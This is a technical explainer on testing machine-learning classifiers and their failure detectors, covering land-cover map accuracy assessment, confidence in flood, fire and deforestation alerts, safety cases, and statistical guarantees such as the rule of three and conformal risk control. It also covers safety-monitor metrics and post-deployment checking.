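The main guide for scientific land-cover maps is *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025), a protocol endorsed by a working group of the world's space agencies. It calls a map without an accuracy assessment "an untested hypothesis" and recommends spending at least 30% of a mapping project's budget on the assessment. Many global maps still lack a rigorous assessment, and AI has made new maps much quicker to produce.

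Pontus Olofsson and colleagues set out the recommended method in 2014 in *Good practices for estimating area and assessing accuracy of land change*. The method starts with a *probability sample*, in which every location on the map has a known chance of selection greater than zero. Analysts then establish the true class at each selected location by visiting it or examining better images, and compare that class with the one on the map. They often sample each mapped class separately, because a simple random sample would include very few locations from a rare class.

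Suppose a map of a 100,000-hectare forest marks 2,000 hectares as cleared. Analysts check 600 locations:

| Map label | Mapped area | Locations checked | Cleared in reality | Intact in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 2,000 ha | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Intact | 98,000 ha | 400 | 2 | 398 |

*User's accuracy* is the share of a mapped class that really belongs to it. Here it is 120/200, or 60%, so about 1,200 of the 2,000 hectares marked as cleared are real clearing and 800 are false. In the area marked as intact, loggers had cleared 0.5% of the locations, which corresponds to 490 hectares of missed clearing. The corrected area is then:

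corrected area = mapped area − false area + missed area = 2,000 − 800 + 490 = 1,690 hectares

*Producer's accuracy*, the share of the real clearing that the map shows, is 1,200/1,690, or 71%. The map's overall accuracy is 98.7%, but that is almost no reason to rely on it, because a map that marked the whole forest as intact would be 98.3% accurate.

The 95% confidence interval for the corrected area is wide, from roughly 1,000 to 2,400 hectares, mostly because of the two missed locations. Each of the 400 locations in the area mapped as intact represents 245 hectares, so one more cleared location there would have raised the estimate by 245 hectares. Olofsson (2025), in *Accuracy and Area Estimation*, explains that missed clearing usually lies near mapped clearing. Analysts can therefore sample a belt around the mapped patches separately. If the belt covered 4,000 hectares and they checked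 100 locations in it, each missed location there would represent only 40 hectares.

All these figures depend on the analysts' labels being more accurate than the map's. Under the protocol, map makers should measure the errors in those labels and either reduce them or allow for them in the results. They should also repeat the assessment when a map is updated or extended to a new year, though few projects have the money to do so.

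### Which pixels are wrong?

A user's accuracy of 60% is an average over everything the map marks as cleared, so the accuracy might be 90% on open plains and 20% in shaded valleys. Even with a corrected total area, a ranger still can't tell which patches are wrongly marked as cleared.

The same problem arises when someone uses a global map in a single country. Tyukavina and colleagues advise such users to check a sample from their own region, because accuracy varies from place to place.

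A failure detector scores each pixel, but the scores alone don't show how often the map is right. Under the protocol, a model's own measure of uncertainty doesn't count as an accuracy assessment. The protocol requires accuracy figures for the whole map and for each class, but not for individual pixels. According to the protocol, more users, especially climate modellers, will probably ask for local measures.

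Sampling can test the detector as well as the map. Olofsson notes that analysts may divide a map into any groups that cover it without overlapping, so they could group the pixels by confidence score and check some locations in each group. Suppose the detector gives high scores to 1,200 of the 2,000 hectares marked as cleared, and 85% of the locations checked there were really cleared, compared with 22.5% in the other 800 hectares. User's accuracy for the whole class is still 60%, but the ranger has good reason to visit the high-scoring patches first and get better images of the others.

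### How flood, fire and forest alerts signal doubt

Disaster responders can't wait for a full accuracy assessment of each new map, so some maps come with data that indicate where they may be wrong. The Global Flood Monitoring service, part of the EU's Copernicus programme, maps floods from Sentinel-1 radar images. Three algorithms analyse each image, and the service marks a pixel as flooded if at least two of them detect flooding there. A *likelihood layer* gives each pixel a value from 0 to 100 for how strongly the algorithms' results support flooding. Testing whether these values are calibrated requires comparing them with locations where the presence or absence of flooding has been checked.

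An *exclusion mask* marks places where radar can't detect floodwater reliably, including dense forest, towns, slopes hidden from the radar, and smooth dry surfaces such as sand, which can look like water. Pixels in these places are left unclassified however confident the algorithms are, so the mask can prevent confident errors that a likelihood threshold would let through. The optical flood classifier tested on 19 floods might have benefited from a similar mask, since it did worst in towns and under trees.

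The mask is no help to an aid agency that copies the flood layer into its own map and leaves the mask out.

NASA distributes fire alerts from VIIRS, a heat-sensing instrument on weather satellites, and labels each one low, nominal or high confidence. By day, low confidence is often associated with a weak heat signal or with sunlight glinting off water. High confidence means the heat was strong enough to saturate the sensor. That is good evidence of something very hot but not necessarily of a wildfire, because the source could be a gas flare at an oil field. A fire hidden by thick cloud may produce no alert, so users can't identify missed fires from the confidence labels.

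Later images can help confirm a deforestation alert. RADD, a system based on Sentinel-1 radar, issues a low-confidence alert when it estimates the probability of forest disturbance at more than 85%. It upgrades the alert to high confidence if further images raise the probability above 97.5% within 90 days. Global Forest Watch, a website that publishes such alerts, reserves its highest confidence class for places where more than one alert system has detected a change. Waiting for confirmation saves rangers some wasted journeys but gives loggers time to finish and leave. Rangers might reasonably investigate low-confidence alerts at sites they can reach by road, but wait for confirmation if they would need a helicopter.

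### A safety case for a wildfire detector

A developer can also present the evidence as a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues wrote one for a wildfire classifier on board small satellites in *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for an ML Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection and Alert System* (2022). A group of these satellites could cover a region often enough to give early warning. The hazards include missing a fire and reporting one in the wrong place.

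The main claim is that the classifier meets the safety requirements that engineers derived from these hazards. To support it, the researchers followed AMLAS, a method developed at the University of York. AMLAS divides the argument into smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The requirements address the hazards | An analysis of how a wrong answer could lead to harm |
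| The images are suitable | Checks that they are relevant, complete, balanced and correctly labeled |
| The developers trained the classifier properly | A record of their choices and of tests during development |
| The classifier meets the requirements | Tests on images that the developers did not use |
| It still works as part of the satellite system | Tests after installing it with the other components |

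This structure lets a critic challenge a particular step. For example, if the test images contained few small fires, the critic could accept the record of training but reject the claim that the classifier detects fires early enough.

A safety case for a classifier leaves some questions open. A correct alert is useless if it never reaches the fire service, so the operator also needs evidence about communications and the people who respond. Before launch, there are no images from a new camera in orbit, so developers have to test the classifier on simulated images or images from other satellites, as PhiSat-1's developers did with their cloud classifier. Images from the real camera may then differ from the test images, which is a form of distribution shift.

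Once the satellites are working, fire crews will discover false alerts when they arrive and find nothing burning. They will learn of a missed fire only if someone else reports it, so the operator would have to compare the alerts regularly with independent fire records. The operator and the fire service also have to agree on how many missed fires are acceptable, because no regulator has set a limit.

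## How much testing would support a promise about silent errors?

Suppose a developer promises that a classifier with a detector will make at most 1 silent error per 1,000 answered images, which is a selective risk of 0.1%. The program in the British silent trial missed something significant in about one in 400 of the X-rays it cleared, which is above the promised rate. Even a test without a single error shows only that the error rate is probably below some limit, not that it is zero.

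### The rule of three

If the true selective risk is p, the chance that n independent answers are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a classifier answers n test images without an error, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate for answered images is about 3/n. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. *Missing data as data* credits this *rule of three* to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A limit of 0.001 requires about 3,000 answered images without an error. If the classifier answers only 20% of images, the developer has to label about 15,000 to get 3,000 answers.

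A test that finds errors can still support the promise, but it has to be larger.

| Silent errors found | Answered images needed | Images needed at 20% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 23,700 |
| 3 | 7,800 | 38,800 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 52,600 |

The developer has to choose the test's size in advance, because stopping once the figures look good would make the limit too optimistic. Many good systems will also fail a small test. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, half the promised limit, a test of 3,000 answers has a 78% chance of containing at least one error.

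Some standard formulas for confidence intervals fail when a test finds no errors. The common Wald interval, for example, would run from 0% to 0%. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* that an interval reduced to a single point hides the uncertainty. They studied 24 medical imaging tasks and found that reliable intervals needed from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the task and the measure.

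The rule also assumes that the answers are independent and that the developer would notice any error. Ten X-rays of one patient, for example, provide less evidence than X-rays of ten patients. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which discusses the same rule for drug trials, advises readers to ask, before relying on a count of zero, how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm.

When a disease is rare, a promise of few silent errors may be almost worthless. If 1 person in 1,000 has the disease, a classifier that always answers "normal" makes only 1 silent error per 1,000 answers. A more useful promise would limit the share of patients with the disease who receive a false all-clear. To show that this share is at most 1%, a developer needs about 300 patients with the disease and no false all-clear among them. If 6 women in 1,000 at a screening programme have breast cancer, finding 300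 cases would take about 50,000 examinations. Showing that the share is at most 0.1% would take about 500,000. An archive could provide enough cases sooner, but their cancers might be easier to recognize than those in ordinary screening.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

The rule of three applies to a threshold that the developer fixed before the test. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a way to choose the threshold and limit the selective risk with the same labelled images. The user sets a target risk and a small probability δ that the guarantee will fail. The software then ranks the images by confidence score and tries a threshold near the middle. It counts the n images answered and the k errors among them, and calculates an upper limit b on the selective risk:

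sum from j = 0 to k of C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / t

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j images from n, and t is the number of thresholds the software will try. The left side is the chance of seeing k errors or fewer if the true rate were b. If b is below the target, the software tries a lower threshold, so the classifier answers more images. Otherwise it tries a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range, so t is about log₂ of the number of images. With no errors, one threshold and δ = 0.05, the equation reduces to the rule of three.

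Dividing δ by t accounts for the chance of being misled at each try. For the promise of 0.1% at 95% confidence and 20% coverage, this raises the requirement to about 5,700 answered images without an error, or 28,500 images in all. If the developer instead chose the threshold on one set of images and tested it once on another, the second set would need only 15,000 images.

A guarantee can be meaningless if it ignores how many detectors were tested. Suppose a developer tests 20 detectors, each with a true selective risk just above 0.1%, and their errors are unrelated. Each has about a 5% chance of passing a test of 3,000 answers, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. If the developer reports only that one, the result will look like a 95% guarantee.

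Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, using a network that classified 93.5% of them correctly. They used about 5,000 photographs to choose a threshold for a target error rate of 1% and another 5,000 to check it. On the second set, the classifier labelled 78.6% of the photographs and got 0.92% of those wrong, so it met the target.

They report a guaranteed limit of 0.99% for this threshold, with 99.9% confidence, but their own equation gives a limit of about 1.5%. That figure is based on the photographs used to choose the threshold, of which the classifier answered about 3,900 and got about 31 wrong.

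### Conformal risk control

*Conformal risk control*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*, limits an average loss instead. The loss can be any measure of harm that has a maximum, B, and never increases as the system becomes more cautious. Let λ stand for the degree of caution and Lᵢ(λ) for the loss on labelled image i. The developer chooses the smallest λ for which:

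(L₁(λ) + L₂(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Adding B assumes that the next image will have the worst possible loss. The expected loss on that image is then at most α, provided the labelled images and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of arrival was equally likely. In one test, software outlined polyps, which are growths in the bowel, and the target was to miss at most 10% of each polyp on average. With 1,000 labelled images, the software missed an average of 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data.

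To apply this to silent errors, a developer can set the loss to 1 when the system accepts a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold can change a 1 to a 0 but never the reverse. If the system makes k silent errors on n images, a limit of 0.1% requires (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ 0.001, so 999 images without a silent error are enough.

This is far fewer than 15,000 because the guarantee is weaker. It limits silent errors as a share of all images, and at 20% coverage, 1 silent error per 1,000 images is 1 per 200 answers. It also holds only on average over the sets of labelled images the developer might have drawn. An unlucky set can produce a threshold with a much higher risk, whereas Geifman and El-Yaniv's method limits the chance of this.

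The method can't be applied directly to selective risk, which sometimes rises when the threshold rises. In the ten-case example, it was 14% at 70% coverage but 33% at 30%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that with such losses, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. One remedy is to replace each loss with its highest value at the same threshold or any higher one, but this may make the system refer many more images. Applying a similar correction to the average loss adds fewer referrals, but *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that the guarantee then holds only as the sample becomes very large.

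### When the average hides the errors that matter

A system can meet its guarantee on average and still miss many important errors. In *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control*, Paul, Shovo and Lee (2026) studied software that outlines skin lesions in photographs and breast lesions in ultrasound scans. A second network flagged pixels that the software might have put on the wrong side of the outline, so a reviewer could check them. The target was to leave at most 20% of the wrong pixels unflagged on average.

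With one threshold for the whole image, the detector met this target, leaving 18.1% of wrong pixels unflagged in the skin photographs and 17.9% in the ultrasound scans. But it left unflagged about a third of the wrong pixels that were more than five pixels from the outline, where the software may have omitted part of a lesion. Most wrong pixels lie close to the outline, so they largely determine the average, although a reviewer following the outline would probably see them anyway. Paul and colleagues therefore set separate thresholds for pixels near the outline and pixels far from it.

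| Images | Far errors unflagged, one threshold | Far errors unflagged, separate thresholds | Share of image flagged, one and separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs | 31.8% | 19.3% | 9.8% and 11.4% |
| Breast ultrasound | 36.4% | 20.9% | 15.1% and 20.0% |
| Other skin collection, same thresholds | 37.1% | 26.2% | 12.4% and 13.9% |
| Other skin collection, thresholds reset | 34.9% | 19.3% | 13.4% and 16.2% |

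The third row shows the effect of distribution shift. The old thresholds were wrong for the new images, which were not exchangeable with the labelled ones, just as the chest X-ray cut-offs did not transfer between hospitals. Resetting the thresholds with 100 labelled images from the new collection brought the average back below 20%. The figures in the last row are averages over 100 random splits of that collection. With separate thresholds, the share of far errors left unflagged still exceeded 20% in 41 of the splits, which the guarantee allows. A hospital would have only one set of labelled images and wouldn't know whether the resulting thresholds left more than 20% of far errors unflagged.

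New thresholds also can't fix a detector that doesn't react to an error. In one case, the software missed a small lesion completely and the second network barely responded to it. Revealing the whole lesion would have required flagging a large part of the image.

In the same way, averages can hide groups of patients, such as people who have had brain surgery. To test the promise for these patients alone, a developer would need 3,000 answered scans from them. If they account for 5% of answered scans in ordinary practice, the developer would have to collect 60,000 answered scans to get that many. At 20% coverage, that would take 300,000 scans in total.

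### Does a detector multiply safety?

Developers might hope to avoid such large tests by multiplying two rates that are easier to measure. If a classifier is wrong on 5% of images and its detector misses 10% of errors, silent errors should make up 0.5% of all images. The calculation is correct if the 10% comes from this classifier's own errors on the kind of images it will meet in use:

silent errors per image = classifier's error rate × share of its own errors that the detector misses

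A detector's miss rate on one classifier's errors may be very different from its miss rate on another classifier's errors, or on images that researchers have blurred on purpose. Suppose that out of 10,000 images, a classifier gets 400 wrong because of blur and 100 wrong because a harmless growth looks like a cancer. The detector misses 2% of the blur errors and 42% of the look-alike errors, or 10% of all 500 errors. If the developer then retrains the classifier to handle blur, and only the look-alike errors remain, the detector's miss rate rises to 42%.

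| | Blur errors | Look-alike errors | All errors | Missed by the detector | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 400 | 100 | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| After retraining | 50 | 100 | 150 | 43 | 29% |

Multiplying the new error rate of 1.5% by the old miss rate predicts 15 silent errors, but there are 43. The classifier makes 70% fewer errors overall, but only 14% fewer silent errors. If retraining had also added 20 look-alike errors, the classifier would still have been much more accurate than before, but silent errors would have risen slightly, to about 51.

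In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022) found in simulated driving tests that improving the network that drove the car could make a separate safety monitor less effective. In some cases, further training made the network safer when driving alone but made the car less safe with the network and monitor working together.

A *common-cause failure* occurs when one cause makes both a component and its safeguard fail. In 1996, an Ariane 5 launch failed because the rocket's main inertial reference unit and its backup ran the same software and shut down after the same numerical error. A classifier and its detector can also share training images, features or wrong labels, so both may learn the same shortcut, such as treating a chest drain as a sign of a collapsed lung.

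*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini) reports clear evidence that combining differently designed programs improves reliability, but engineers have long disagreed about how much. Designs in which one program checks another are less controversial, but *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) shows that their benefit is just as hard to assess.

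The safest course is to run the complete system on labelled images and count its silent errors directly. A developer who instead multiplies the classifier's error rate by the detector's miss rate still needs a test with many classifier errors. If a test contains 40 errors, about as many as the breast ultrasound benchmark did, and the detector misses four, the measured miss rate is 10%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 24%, so if the classifier is wrong on 5% of images, silent errors could make up 0.14% to 1.2% of all images.

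### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Counting silent errors gives them all equal weight, however harmful they are, and leaves out the correct answers that a detector withholds. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures that can account for both the harm of each error and the withheld correct answers. The measures are for *runtime monitors*, components that check for dangerous errors while a system is running, and a failure detector is one kind.

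- **Safety gain** is the average improvement in safety from adding the monitor.
- **Residual hazard** is the average difference in safety between the monitored system and one that makes no errors.
- **Availability cost** is the average amount of useful work lost because of the monitor.

In the simplest version, every silent error counts as a loss of one unit of safety and every false alarm as a loss of one unit of useful work. The detector in the first section's example caught 300 of 500 errors in 10,000 images and raised 700 false alarms. Its safety gain is 0.03 (300/10,000), its residual hazard is 0.02 (200/10,000) and its availability cost is 0.07 (700/10,000). The safety gain and residual hazard add up to 0.05, the classifier's error rate.

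Weighting the errors by harm can change the detector's measured benefit. Suppose 100 of the 500 errors are missed cancers, which each count as one unit of harm, and the other 400 are false findings, which each count as a tenth of a unit. If the detector catches 30 of the missed cancers and 270 of the false findings, it still catches 60% of the errors, but it removes only 57 of the 140 units of harm, or 41%. The safety gain is 0.0057 and the residual hazard is 0.0083.

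Guerin and colleagues tried the measures on a simulated car that had to brake for a pedestrian. They ran the same scene 53 times with faults such as smoke or missing pixels in the camera image. When they scored the monitor on the pedestrian detector's errors, it removed about three quarters of the hazard and reduced availability by only 0.065. But it prevented only half of the car's accidents, and the car's availability fell by 80% because a single alarm stopped it for the rest of the run.

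False alarms can also reduce safety. In another test, a monitor checked the emergency landing sites that a drone's software had chosen. Rejecting a good site sometimes left the drone with no safe place to land. In a hospital, referrals after false alarms could also reduce safety if they delayed urgent scans or led reviewers to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

### Checking the promise after deployment

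A test before deployment supports the promise only for the mix of images it contained. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that an error rate weighted by how often each input occurs in use is the "probability of failure on demand" in IEC 61508, an international safety standard. The mix can change whenever a hospital buys a scanner or starts serving different patients, so its staff have to keep measuring the error rate.

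Testers often learn the true classes late, and later for some patients than for others. A patient with a suspicious result has further tests, which soon show whether the answer was right. A patient with a false all-clear may not learn of the cancer until two years later, perhaps at another hospital. For a flood map, testers may never learn the true classes, because the water can drain away before anyone visits.

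A hospital can get less biased figures by having radiologists read a random sample of the answered scans, but this is slow. If the classifier answers 40 scans a day and a radiologist checks four of them, checking 3,000 would take 750 days. If the error rate rose from 0.1% to 1% after a software fault, the first error in the sample would appear after 25 days on average. By then, the classifier would have made about ten silent errors. Checking all 40 scans each day would reveal the fault much sooner but save no reading time.

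The hospital also needs to know where its evidence is thin. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide a system's use into situations, such as rain or clear weather for a car, and keep a separate record of successes and failures for each. They express how little is known about a situation as:

uncertainty = W / (number of checked cases + W)

W is usually the number of possible outcomes, which is two for success and failure. If a hospital had checked 3,000 X-rays from its fixed scanner and eight from a portable one, the uncertainty would be 0.07% for the fixed scanner and 20% for the portable one. A single error rate for both would hide how little the hospital knew about the portable scanner. Herd and colleagues applied the method to software that detects people in road scenes and found weak spots and gaps in the data that an overall failure rate had concealed.

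Software updates are a further problem because, as Guerin and colleagues warn, a monitor's results apply only to the model on which it was tested. Paul and colleagues require new calibration whenever the outlining software changes. A hospital that checked four scans a day and had its classifier replaced every year would never collect 3,000 checked answers from any one version.
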